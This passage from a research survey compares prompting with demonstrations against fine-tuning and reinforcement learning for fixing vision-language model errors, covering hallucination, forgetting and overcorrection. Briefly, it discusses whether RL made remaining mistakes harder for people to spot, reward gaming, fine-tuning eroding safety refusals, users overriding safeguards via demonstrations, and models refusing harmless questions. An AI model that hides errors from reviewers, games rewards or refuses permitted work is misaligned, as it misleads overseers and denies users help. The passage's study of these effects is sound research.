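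They trained three models with DAPO, a relative of GRPO that skips questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. They also tested a version, DAPO-V, that penalises mistakes more heavily when people find them hard to spot. With $C=1$ for a correct answer and $C=0$ for a wrong one, and $a$ for the share of people who judged the claim correctly, its reward is

$$R=C-\lambda'(1-a)(1-C)$$

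During training, $\lambda'$ rises if the model makes too many hard-to-spot mistakes and falls otherwise. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would cancel these weights, so DAPO-V only subtracts the mean. The table shows accuracy on ITHV test questions before training, after DAPO and after DAPO-V.

| Model | All questions | Obvious hallucinations | Elusive hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
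| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.5% → 70.0% → 72.8% | 50.5% → 76.6% → 77.7% | 27.9% → 44.5% → 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.9% → 77.8% → 78.3% | 66.0% → 82.6% → 82.9% | 37.9% → 58.9% → 64.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 60.7% → 77.3% → 79.0% | 53.4% → 80.6% → 82.0% | 32.7% → 56.8% → 65.1% |

Both methods corrected many errors, but the mistakes that remained after ordinary DAPO were harder for people to spot. Ten participants looked at 100 hallucinated sentences from the image descriptions of each version of the LLaVA model. They detected 70% of the original model's hallucinations, 60% of those after DAPO and 77.2% of those after DAPO-V.

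On the test questions, DAPO removed 58% of the LLaVA model's errors on obvious hallucinations but only 36% of those on elusive ones. As a result, a larger share of the remaining errors are of a kind that people miss. The same may have happened in the model's descriptions, so the drop to 60% does not mean that it learned to conceal its errors.

Training on checked answers improved open-ended description much less. With DAPO, the share of COCO captions with an invented object fell from 29.6% to 28.8% for the LLaVA model and by about three percentage points for the two Qwen models.

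Rewarding captions directly is difficult because, as *CapRL++* (2026) notes, many different captions can describe the same image accurately. Exact matching would reject most good captions, while using a reward model brings back the risk of gaming.

*VCap* (2026) lists several substitutes that researchers have tried: rewards based on questions about the picture, on finding an error in a caption, on balancing precision against recall, and on written grading criteria. *LineupRL* (2026) turns description into an identification task. Its captioner describes a line chart, and a separate language model has to pick out the right data series from similar ones using only the caption. The captioner's reward is how often that model succeeds, so a vague caption gets a low reward. *LineupRL* tests only charts, but in a version for photographs, "a peacock with three legs" would distinguish the three-legged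 bird from ordinary ones, while "a peacock on grass" would not.

In *Mitigating Image Captioning Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train the VLM on each picture as it arrives, using a learned reward built on CLIP. The VLM writes five candidate captions, and a few update steps make the higher-scoring ones more likely. The weights return to their original values before the next picture, so the correction, like a demonstration, lasts for only one request. On AMBER, the share of LLaVA-7B's captions with an invented object fell from 36.4% to 30.8%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 51.0% to 49.9%. InstructBLIP's hallucination rate fell by a similar amount, and its captions mentioned more of the real objects.

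### Preference training compared with instruction tuning

Sun and colleagues tested both kinds of training on LLaVA-7B. They added 122,000 instruction examples from existing human-labelled datasets. MMBench is a general multiple-choice test.

| Training | POPE (F1) | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction data | 76.0 | 1.3 | 81.0 | 38.7 |
| Original data, then RLHF | 78.2 | 1.4 | 85.4 | 40.0 |
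| Original and added instruction data | 82.7 | 1.8 | 86.3 | 52.1 |
| Original and added data, then Fact-RLHF | 81.5 | 2.1 | 94.1 | 51.4 |

Better instruction data improved every score more than plain RLHF did. Fact-RLHF then raised the two scores for open-ended answers but slightly lowered the other two. The comparison does not control for the amount of data, since the RLHF stage used 10,000 human preferences. Some of the added instruction data also has the same yes/no format as POPE.

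The researchers also used the Fact-RLHF reward model to remove 30% to 70% of the original instruction data before ordinary tuning. LLaVA-Bench scores rose only from 81.0 to between 81.2 and 81.8, and the other scores hardly changed. Filtering the data was not a substitute for learning from bad answers, although a weak reward model could also explain the result.

The RLHF-V study separates the two stages more clearly. The table shows the share of Muffin's answers in which human judges found each kind of hallucination.

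| Training | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% | 74.7% |
| Instruction tuning on VQAv2 | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 65.1% |
| The same, then ordinary DPO | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 57.5% |
| The same, then DPO with extra weight on corrections | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% | 55.5% |

Instruction tuning accounted for half of the overall reduction, 9.6 of 19.2 points. It helped with numbers but not with objects or positions, which improved only with preference training. The extra weight on corrected words made little difference; two percentage points amount to three of the 146 answers. The two stages again used different examples. Instruction tuning used short answers to questions in VQAv2, and preference training used corrections to longer answers.

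For reinforcement learning with checked answers, Yue and colleagues report the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-2B after each stage of training. On MMK12, a set of school science and mathematics problems, accuracy was 37.5% before training, 36.4% after instruction tuning on general reasoning examples, and 51.4% after GRPO on MMK12's own training questions. On the geometry problems, it rose from 19.0% to 38.7% with instruction tuning and to 55.4% with GRPO. The GRPO stage used the same kind of problem as the test, so these gains do not show that GRPO would beat instruction tuning on the same examples.

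## Side effects and durability of each correction

Suppose a correction gets the model to report three legs for the three-legged peacock. The developer still has to check whether the model reads text and answers ordinary questions as well as before, and whether another flaw, such as object hallucination, has become worse. The correction may also stop working, for example if a user rewords the question, removes the demonstrations or trains the model again.

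### Both corrections on one benchmark

Few studies measure the side effects of demonstrations and of training on the same model. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?*, did so for BLIP-2, an early VLM with 3.8 billion parameters. They collected questions that it answered wrongly, corrected the answers one at a time, and computed three scores. Reliability is the share of wrong answers that become right. Generality is the share that are also right when the question or picture takes a different form. Locality measures side effects:

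$$\text{locality}=\frac{\text{unrelated questions with the same answer as before}}{\text{all unrelated questions}}$$

*ComprehendEdit* (2024) points out that locality measures whether a model's answers stay the same after an edit, not whether they are correct. The score therefore rises when a wrong answer is left unchanged and falls when it is corrected.

| Correction of BLIP-2 | Reliability | Generality (reworded questions) | Locality, text questions | Locality, image questions |
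|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 99.7% | 91.6% | 48.8% | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning the language model's last layer | 57.7% | 46.7% | 21.7% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning the connector | 60.6% | 49.8% | 100% | 8.5% |
| MEND | 98.5% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 96.7% |

The demonstrations look more reliable than they are, because the prompt also contained the corrected answer. That prompt changed BLIP-2's answers to almost every unrelated question about an image, although the model's weights stayed the same. BLIP-2 was trained mostly on single image–text pairs, and models trained this way tend to get worse when the prompt contains demonstrations, so newer models may do better.

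Ordinary fine-tuning corrected fewer answers and disturbed nearly as many unrelated ones. Changing only the connector left answers to text-only questions intact, but only because those questions do not use the connector. MEND also changes the weights, but it uses a second network, trained beforehand on other corrections, to turn each fine-tuning update into a narrower one. Its results show that weight changes can be precise if the training method is designed to make them so.

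### Forgetting after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, and the usual training loss depends only on the new examples. An update that improves leg-counting can therefore damage another ability without raising the loss.

Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of catastrophic forgetting in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They used LoRA to train LLaVA-7B on handwritten digits, and its accuracy on digits rose from 57.0% to 99.7%. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 56.7% to 7.0%, which is below the 10% expected from guessing. The tuned model answered "The airplane is 8" when asked about a photograph of an aeroplane.

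GPT-3.5 graded the answers and marked this one wrong. Zhai and colleagues also tried a more lenient grader that picks the class name closest to the model's answer. With that grader, accuracy on the photographs fell only from 68.1% to 62.0%, so the model could still recognise most of the objects. It had mainly learned to answer with digits when it shouldn't.

Some losses remained even under lenient grading. For example, after training on CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy on digits fell from 46.1% to 12.8%. This model tended to answer with the closest of the ten class names it was trained on, so it called 62% of African hunting dogs "dog".

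Brief fine-tuning sometimes improved accuracy on other image datasets. Training only the connector for one pass through CIFAR-100, a set with 100 classes, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 56.7% to 64.5%, but after three passes it had fallen to 31.5%. *Information-Regularized Attention for Visual-Centric Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for two InternVL models, whose average score over 18 benchmarks improved early in supervised training and then became unstable. A developer who tests only the target task would not know when to stop training.

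Forgetting also depends on which weights the developer trains. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-OneVision on five skills, one after another: classifying birds, counting, answering medical questions, reading text in images and reading clocks. They also tracked eight general benchmarks, where the model averaged 76.4 before training. The table shows score changes in points.

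| Trained part | Gain on each new skill, average | General benchmarks after all five |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +29.9 | −27.4 |
| Vision encoder | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Connector | +2.3 | −1.3 |
| Language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Its attention layers only | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| Its feed-forward layers only | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| Feed-forward layers, output matrices frozen | +30.5 | −2.1 |

Attention layers mostly move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, and their output matrices add the result to the vector from which the model predicts the next word. Zhu and colleagues therefore suspected that training these matrices makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer it was just trained on.

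They tested this by training the model to count and then asking it for captions. When they trained all of the feed-forward weights, number words became more probable in the captions, and the model wrote sentences such as "There are 2 photos in the photo". The stronger this bias was, the more the model's scores on general benchmarks dropped, both over the course of training and across methods (a rank correlation of 0.84). The model recovered part of that drop when it later learned a different skill, which would be surprising if the counting training had erased the knowledge.

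This is relevant to the leg-counting correction, which would also train a model to answer with numbers. Training only the attention layers looks like a sensible precaution, although the benefit varies. With this approach, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's general scores rose by 0.6 points, while LLaVA-NeXT's fell by 7.7 points, compared with a fall of 35.9 when the whole language model was trained.

Training a model on a very different kind of output can almost entirely destroy an ability it had before. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), Qwen3-VL-4B's score on POPE fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training on robot movements alone. A score so far below chance suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. Mixing in an equal amount of general visual question answering did not prevent the damage. In VLGuard, mixing in ordinary examples did preserve much of LLaVA's willingness to answer harmless questions,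 but both kinds of example there called for text answers.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) concludes that robot models keep knowledge of earlier tasks even when their performance drops, based partly on how quickly they relearn those tasks. This more optimistic finding is compatible with the previous one, which concerns questions about pictures rather than earlier robot tasks.

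Model size may also affect forgetting. *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* (2024) cites forgetting of 87.3% in the 12-billion-parameter version of PaLM-E, a Google model for robots, and 3.9% in the 562-billion-parameter version. The other experiments here used VLMs with at most 13 billion parameters, so their results may overstate forgetting in the largest models.

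### Classes left out of training

Fine-tuning can also harm performance on images similar to the training examples. In *On the Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Mrabah, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) studied this in CLIP, which matches images to texts but does not generate text. For each of 11 datasets, they trained CLIP on half of the classes, with 16 images per class, and tested it on each half separately.

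| Method | Trained classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained CLIP, as listed | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| LoRA | 87.1% | 35.0% |
| CoOp (trains only the text prompt) | 85.2% | 69.0% |
| DynSignSparseSGD | 88.1% | 75.3% |

LoRA gained 23 points on the trained classes and lost 29 on the new ones. The real loss is probably larger, because the 64.1% baseline for untrained CLIP is also the study's figure for choosing among all the classes of a dataset. Choosing among only the new half should be easier, so untrained CLIP would probably score higher on those classes. For the same reason, the other methods may have only preserved CLIP's accuracy on new classes, despite their apparent gains.

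DynSignSparseSGD is Mrabah and colleagues' own method. At each step it changes only the weights with the largest gradients, about 0.1% of the total, and moves each by the same small amount. LoRA might have done better if the comparison had allowed settings chosen for each dataset. In a separate test with one image per class and 300 passes through the data, LoRA ended 8.0 points below its peak, while DynSignSparseSGD ended 1.9 points below its own.

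### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised training because it trains on the model's own answers.

Suppose the model answers the peacock question with "2" 60% of the time, "3" 20%, "three" 15% and "It has three legs" 5%. Reinforcement learning that rewards every correct answer equally can remove the wrong answer and keep the others in proportion, at 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. The KL divergence from the original distribution is then ln(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92. If a supervised dataset contains only "It has three legs", training the model to always give that answer produces a divergence of ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.00. Both models always answer correctly, but supervised training has changed the original distribution much more.

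Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges on the perfect solution closest to the starting model. They also trained dozens of models with different settings and found that, at the same accuracy on a new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was the divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment and 71% in language models.

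In the small experiment, a simple network classified handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one. The researchers measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on pictures of clothing. Here they could calculate which correct labels required the least change from the original network. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of target answers matters more than the algorithm.

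Supervised correction could therefore use the model's own correct answers as targets. In a science test, training on these answers without penalising the wrong ones retained about as much as GRPO. SimPO, a preference method related to DPO, used answers from outside the model and behaved more like supervised training, so DPO on corrections written by people or by GPT-4V may not share the advantage of reinforcement learning.

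Images played only a small part in these experiments. The science, mathematics and tool-use tests used a text-only model, Qwen 2.5 3B. Apart from the digits and clothing, the only visual test used OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, to control a simulated robot arm. The model learned to pick up a can, and the researchers measured how much it forgot about opening and closing drawers. None of the tests involved a VLM that answers questions about pictures.

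In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B on medical images, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts, one after the other, and then tested it on 11 general benchmarks. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and CPO is the researchers' own method.

| Benchmark | Before | Supervised | GRPO | GSPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 11 | 59.5 | 44.9 | 53.1 | 50.9 | 64.3 |
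| Object hallucination (POPE) | 87.2 | 84.6 | 83.7 | 80.8 | 87.1 |
| Counting (CountBenchQA) | 82.9 | 66.8 | 70.1 | 68.0 | 85.3 |
| Everyday scenes (RealWorldQA) | 68.2 | 51.2 | 47.6 | 59.9 | 49.4 |

On average, GRPO lost less than half as much as supervised training, but the drop was still large, and GRPO did slightly worse than supervised training on object hallucination. In *RubiCap* (2026), which trains models to write detailed captions, supervised training again lowered scores on general benchmarks the most and reinforcement learning lowered them the least. This is decent evidence that reinforcement learning reduces forgetting in VLMs, but there is little reason to expect it to protect every ability.

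The two groups also disagree about what a developer should measure. Write $p_{\text{old}}$ for the model before the latest round of training and $p_\theta$ for the model after it. Shenfeld and colleagues predict forgetting from the first quantity below, and Luo and colleagues argue for the second:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{old tasks}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

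The second has a firmer basis, because Luo and colleagues prove that it limits how much performance on an old task can fall. The first can substitute for the second only if the tasks are similar enough. But the second requires examples of the old tasks, which the developer may no longer have. CPO avoids this need by recording which weights moved most during each task and penalising later changes to them. CPO maintained or improved most general scores, although the score for everyday scenes still fell by 19 points.

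Later training also weakened the new skills. With supervised training, accuracy on the five tasks averaged 62.8% right after the model learned each one and 40.3% at the end of the sequence. With GRPO, it fell from 59.3% to 48.5%, and with CPO from 69.7% to 67.3%. A trained correction for leg-counting could fade similarly if the developer later trains the model on something else.

### Overcorrection

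A correction can make a model that answered too readily refuse too often. Whether this makes the model worse overall depends on the questions people ask. In the abstention experiment by Shukor and colleagues, 32 demonstrations led IDEFICS-9B to decline about 64 percentage points more of the absurd questions and 8 points more of the sensible ones. About 22% of the test questions were absurd, so in 1,000 questions the demonstrations would produce about 141 additional good refusals and 62 needless ones. If only 2% of users' questions were absurd, the demonstrations would produce about 13 additional good refusals and 78 needless ones. The additional good and needless refusals would be equal in number if about one question in nine were absurd.

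Corrections for object hallucination can similarly make a model say "no" too often. For example, a model might rightly deny 80% of absent objects and confirm 90% of present ones, and a correction might change these figures to 95% and 75%. Its accuracy on POPE would stay at 85%, because half of the questions there concern absent objects. But for someone who asks about present objects nine times out of ten, accuracy would fall from 89% to 77%. Reporting accuracy separately for present and absent objects exposes the problem. LRV-Instruction did well on MME when judged this way.

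An overcorrected model leaves detail out of its captions, as LLaVA-7B did after training on KnowAda's edited captions. Some users would accept less detail in exchange for fewer errors, but a blind person who relies on the caption might not.

Overcorrection usually comes from a one-sided set of examples. For instance, LLaVA refused many harmless questions after being trained on VLGuard's safety examples alone. Demonstrations in the prompt need balance too, but a developer can fix unbalanced ones before the next request. Fixing the same mistake after fine-tuning requires more training or a return to the old weights.

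### Losing safety training

The tendency to refuse dangerous requests also comes from training, so later training can weaken it even if the new examples are harmless. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), a paper on repairing damage from fine-tuning, cites a study of language models titled "Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!"

Visual training had probably weakened LLaVA's refusals in this way before VLGuard restored them. Developers should therefore repeat their safety tests after any fine-tuning, even if it only corrects how a model counts legs. Mixing some safety examples into the new training data is a reasonable precaution, as long as it doesn't cause needless refusals.

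### How long a correction lasts and who controls it

Demonstrations cannot cause forgetting, and their effects, good and bad, end when they leave the context. Until then, leg-counting examples placed at the start of a conversation may also change the answers to later questions about the peacock's feathers or habitat. In small models, even correct demonstrations can make accuracy collapse.

One way to limit the side effects is to add the examples only when they are relevant to the question. SERAC, another method that Cheng and colleagues tested on BLIP-2, stores corrections outside the model and uses a small classifier to determine whether any of them applies to a new question. It left every unrelated text answer unchanged but only 2.9% of the unrelated image answers, presumably because the classifier could not tell which image questions the corrections applied to.

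Anyone who controls the prompt can adapt a correction made by demonstration to their needs, or remove it, without asking the developer. An application can keep its demonstrations in a part of the prompt that users cannot edit, but users can usually add their own examples afterwards. Since models tend to give the latest examples the most weight, demonstrations are a weak safeguard against a user who wants an unsafe answer.

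A correction made by fine-tuning reaches everyone who uses the model, even people who don't know about demonstrations, and users cannot remove it by editing the prompt. It can also change how well demonstrations work later, as instruction tuning did in Idefics2. But if the developer releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can remove the correction with further training, and the developer cannot recall those copies if the correction turns out to have a harmful side effect.

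A developer who has kept the old weights can easily undo a trained correction by restoring them, but this also discards any improvements made since. Further training can sometimes restore knowledge the model lost during fine-tuning without undoing the correction. *MERGETUNE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recovered some of CLIP's earlier knowledge this way, by continuing to train fine-tuned versions to find weights connected by low-loss paths to both the original and the fine-tuned models. However, CLIP is far simpler than a VLM that generates text.

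LoRA offers a compromise because the matrices it adds can stay in a separate file, called an adapter. A provider can load the adapter for some requests and leave it out for others, and the original model remains unchanged. The user cannot remove the adapter by editing the prompt. While loaded, it can do as much harm as any other fine-tuning. LoRA produced both the aeroplane that "is 8" and the 35.0% accuracy on CLIP's new classes. The correction is no longer fully removable if the developer merges the adapter into the main weights, keeps no copy of the originals and trains the merged model further. Subtracting the adapter would then leave the changes that the later training made on top of it.

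## Accuracy and generalisation from the same examples

A developer with 16 solved leg-counting pictures could put them all in one prompt or use them as training data. To find out which corrects more errors, the developer has to start from the same model, use the same 16 pictures, put similar effort into tuning each method, and score both on the same new pictures. If the developer tries ten learning rates but only one set of demonstrations, the results will partly reflect the extra effort spent on fine-tuning.

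Comparisons often fail to meet these conditions. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, attribute the conflicting results on text models to such imbalances. Some studies that favoured fine-tuning gave it more examples or a different size of model, while some that favoured demonstrations fine-tuned for only one pass through the data.

Few experiments on VLMs come close to a fair comparison, and none of those measures object hallucination or abstention. The KoNA experiment and the comparison of the two IDEFICS versions both used far more examples for training than in the prompt. It is still unknown whether prompting or fine-tuning would improve hallucination and abstention more with the same examples.

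### Visual question answering

Gupta, Storkey and Lapata (2025) make the closest comparison in *Meta-Adaptive Prompt Distillation for Few-Shot Visual Question Answering*. They built a VLM from CLIP, the language model Qwen2.5-7B and a connector with about 24 million trainable weights. For each test task, they either put one to eight solved examples in the prompt or used them to train the connector for at most 30 steps.

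The four tasks come from VL-ICL Bench. The model has to learn invented names for objects, work out which arithmetic operation a question mark stands for, count the objects that have a given attribute, or transcribe highlighted text. The table shows accuracy averaged over the different numbers of examples. The methods in the first two rows start from the same connector, which the researchers trained beforehand on prompts with demonstrations. Those in the next two start from a connector trained with the researchers' own method, MAPD, which teaches it to learn from a few examples.

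| Starting point and use of the examples | Invented names | Hidden operation | Counting | Reading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared for demonstrations, examples in the prompt | 51.1% | 20.6% | 24.1% | 23.8% |
| Prepared for demonstrations, examples as training data | 64.5% | 30.9% | 30.9% | 18.9% |
| MAPD, examples in the prompt | 53.3% | 9.6% | 12.3% | 7.3% |
| MAPD, examples as training data | 77.9% | 47.7% | 31.4% | 26.4% |
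| LoRA in all layers of the language model | 55.1% | 13.3% | 15.1% | 10.4% |
| LoRA in the first 16 layers only | 67.3% | 25.5% | 30.0% | 23.8% |

Training did better than prompting on three of the four tasks, even with the connector prepared for demonstrations, so a handful of examples can be enough to train on. But the LoRA rows show that the result depends heavily on the set-up. With LoRA in every layer (about 300 million trainable weights), the model had trouble converging in 30 steps and did worse than the best prompted model on three tasks. With LoRA in half the layers, it did better on three tasks and equally well on the fourth. Someone who tested only the first version could have concluded that demonstrations are better.

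The size of the advantage may not carry over to current VLMs. When Gupta and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter language model, the connector prepared for demonstrations learned invented names about equally well from the prompt (48.3%) and from training (47.5%). Their model was also weak at using demonstrations, whereas Qwen3-VL-8B gained a lot from them in the ActICL experiments, which used a different selection of VL-ICL Bench tasks. Nobody seems to have trained Qwen3-VL-8B on the same examples.

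Training needed far more examples in another experiment. *HIFICL* (2026) tests a lightweight training method on Idefics2, and the method needed about 300 training examples to overtake eight random demonstrations at captioning COCO photographs. The two results need not conflict. MAPD's connector had already been trained to adapt to small tasks, each with one narrow rule. Captioning is a broad task, and Idefics2 could already do it fairly well once it had seen the expected style.

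### Medical imaging

Labelled medical images are scarce, so how to use a few of them is a practical question. In *Optimizing a Multimodal Large Language Model for Ultrasound-Based Thyroid Nodule Malignancy Classification*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o whether nodules in ultrasound images were cancerous. They put ten textbook cases in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on 40 other images, or did both. They used another ten images to monitor the fine-tuning. All versions had the same detailed written instruction.

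Each score is an AUC, the probability that the model rates a random malignant nodule as more suspicious than a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Test images | Instruction only | 10 demonstrations | Fine-tuned on 40 images | Fine-tuned, with 10 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 selected public images | 0.704 | 0.647 | 0.791 | 0.866 |
| 1,000 public images | 0.573 | 0.613 | 0.615 | 0.689 |
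| 84 nodules with unclear biopsies | 0.668 | 0.629 | 0.717 | 0.836 |

Fine-tuning clearly beat demonstrations on the first set, but the two were practically equal on the largest set, even though fine-tuning used four times as many images. Combining them worked best on every set. The combination also used the most labelled images, so part of its lead may come from the extra data, but the fine-tuned model could evidently still use demonstrations. The combination still missed 12 of the 43 cancers among the nodules with unclear biopsies. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, none of the three methods improved significantly on the written instruction, so the ranking doesn't hold for every model.

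*MedICL* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) instead used a shared pool of examples. Its method picks demonstrations for LLaVA-Med, a 7-billion-parameter medical VLM, from the training data of three question-answering datasets. It matches the type of scan and body part, checks that the model can reproduce each demonstration's answer, and combines the answers from three sets of demonstrations. On open questions about radiology images (VQA-RAD), this raised the score from 29.7% to 43.6%, but LLaVA-Med fine-tuned on the dataset scored 61.5%. Fine-tuning also led by 33 and 17 points on open questions in the other two datasets.

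That is a large advantage for training, but the comparison is loose. Park and colleagues took the fine-tuned scores from the original LLaVA-Med study rather than running the fine-tuning themselves, and their own method also trains a small answer classifier on the same data. The result does illustrate that fine-tuning can learn from every example in a large pool, while each prompt holds only a few.

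Other medical studies compare different models on the same examples. *Assessing Large Multimodal Models for One-Shot Learning and Interpretability* gives GPT-4o and three other VLMs one image per class and compares them with 14 image-only methods on the same training and test images. The VLMs did better. According to *Comparative study of advanced reasoning versus baseline large-language models for histopathological diagnosis*, Ono and colleagues found that 20 demonstrations raised GPT-4V's accuracy from about 40% to about 90% on slides of diseased brain tissue. An image network needed 100 labelled examples to match that accuracy. These results show that a large pretrained model can learn from very few images, but they don't show whether fine-tuning the same model would have worked better.

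### Ten labelled images and a trained prompt

A soft prompt is a middle option between demonstrations in the prompt and fine-tuning. It consists of vectors that take the place of words in the prompt but don't correspond to actual words. Training adjusts these vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, compares soft prompts with LoRA and with written prompts on Qwen3-VL-8B. The task is to draw boxes around objects in 20 specialised domains, such as aerial photographs, industrial parts and dental scans, with ten labelled images per domain.

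The measure is mean average precision, or mAP. It first scores how well a predicted box fits the real one:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area covered by at least one of the boxes}}$$

If both boxes measure 10 by 10 and one sits 2 units to the side, the overlap is 80, the combined area is 120 and the IoU is 0.67. That box counts as correct at a threshold of 0.65 but not at 0.70. For each class of object $c$ and threshold $\tau$, average precision (AP) averages the share of predicted boxes that are correct over different levels of recall. With $C$ classes and the ten thresholds 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95,

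$$\text{mAP}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{\tau}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\text{AP}_c(\tau)$$

A perfect model scores 100 on the scale used here.

| Method | Trained numbers | mAP, average of 20 domains |
|---|---|---|
| Class names only | 0 | 10.8 |
| Class names and hand-written instructions | 0 | 11.3 |
| Prompt found by automatic search (GEPA) | 0 | 11.6 |
| Prompt found by automatic search (DetPO) | 0 | 12.5 |
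| LoRA, best of six sizes | 174.6 million | 14.2 |
| Soft prompt of one to three tokens | 7,168 on average | 14.2 |

None of the written prompts included the labelled images as demonstrations. The search methods used the images to find better wording, and the hand-written instructions did not require them. LoRA beat the best written prompt by 1.7 points, but the study did not compare it with prompts that contained demonstrations.

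The soft prompt worked because its trained tokens go between the image and the text and because they start as copies of the token for a blank space, so at first they hardly change what the prompt means. Across nine domains, this position averaged 12.4 mAP, compared with 9.6 when the tokens came before the image. Too many tokens could be harmful, and in one domain, using eight reduced the score from 27.6 to 5.9.

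The two methods have equal averages but differ widely on individual domains. LoRA did much better on aerial images (20.2 against 9.0), and the soft prompt did better on sports (13.8 against 9.6). Neither got above 1 on medical images, though Grounding DINO, a specialised detector, reached 35.3 there after fine-tuning on the same images. The study suggests that the VLM lacks medical knowledge for a prompt to bring out. But the detector learned from only ten images per domain, so training the VLM differently might also have worked.

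The researchers also tuned the soft prompt and LoRA unequally, choosing the number of soft tokens separately for each domain but using one LoRA size for all 20. They describe the LoRA training in two incompatible ways, once as 30 passes through the data in batches of 32 and once as 70 steps in batches of two. LoRA reached 14.8 when the prompt included written instructions, but they did not test the soft prompt with those instructions.

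The main scores come from single training runs, and the study reports a spread of 20–28% between soft-prompt runs with different random seeds. On pictures of lacrosse, for example, three soft-prompt runs scored 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2. LoRA varied less in six of the eight domains where the researchers repeated the training. The repeated runs in those eight domains average 11.3 for the soft prompt and 12.3 for LoRA, compared with 10.0 for the untrained model. Nearly all of the gap between the two methods comes from one domain, where the evaluation settings also differed between runs. Without that domain, the averages are 10.0 for the soft prompt and 10.1 for LoRA, compared with 7.5 for the untrained model. The tie therefore seems plausible on average, but a single soft-prompt run could give a much worse result than a single LoRA run.

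The researchers also measured forgetting on NaturalBench, a set of difficult questions about photographs. The LoRA that matched the soft prompt lost 35% of the original score of 37.1, which leaves about 24, and the largest LoRA lost 56%. The soft prompt lost nothing because the researchers removed it before asking these questions. A developer can unload a LoRA adapter too, so the comparison is not quite like-for-like. The soft prompt's effect on unrelated questions while it is in place remains untested. The smallest LoRA, trained on one domain, caused no measurable loss in the model's ability to locate described objects, so forgetting depends a good deal on the size of the change.

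An additional experiment with a robot model, π0.5, suggests that soft prompts can reduce performance when the model is already competent. Training a soft prompt on ten recorded examples of opening a drawer reduced the model's success rate from 30.0% to 21.7%, while training with LoRA on the same examples raised it to at least 66.7%. Stopping the soft prompt's training early gave 45.0%. At turning on a tap, which the original model almost never managed, the soft prompt did better than LoRA (31.7% against 21.7–26.7%).

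### Controlled experiments with text alone

Experiments on text models control the examples more strictly, because researchers can invent facts or languages that the models cannot have seen. Their results may not carry over to pictures, since VLMs learn less from demonstrations with images than from text ones.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented information, either in the prompt or as training data, and tested whether it could draw conclusions that followed from it. One set described fictional celebrities, such as the director of a particular film. For some of them, the name always came before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name.

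The model answered almost every question correctly with the whole set in the prompt but almost none after ordinary fine-tuning, although guessing among the four options would get 25%. The fine-tuned model always chose a name that had appeared in the answer position during training, regardless of the description. It had learned which names come after descriptions instead of which person each description fits.

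Prompting was also more accurate than fine-tuning, by smaller margins, on simpler reversals, where "femp are more dangerous than glon" implies that glon are less dangerous than femp. It was clearly more accurate on deductions that combine two statements. Its advantage was smaller on a larger set of 2,200 short documents about 110 invented categories, which copied the structure of real facts about animals and objects. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals on this set, perhaps because the model could infer the answers from related facts. Neither method did well on categories for which the model had learned only one fact.

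Prompting and fine-tuning did not always use the same examples. For the largest sets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the model did worse with longer prompts. This difference probably doesn't explain the advantage of prompting, since it left the prompt with less information.

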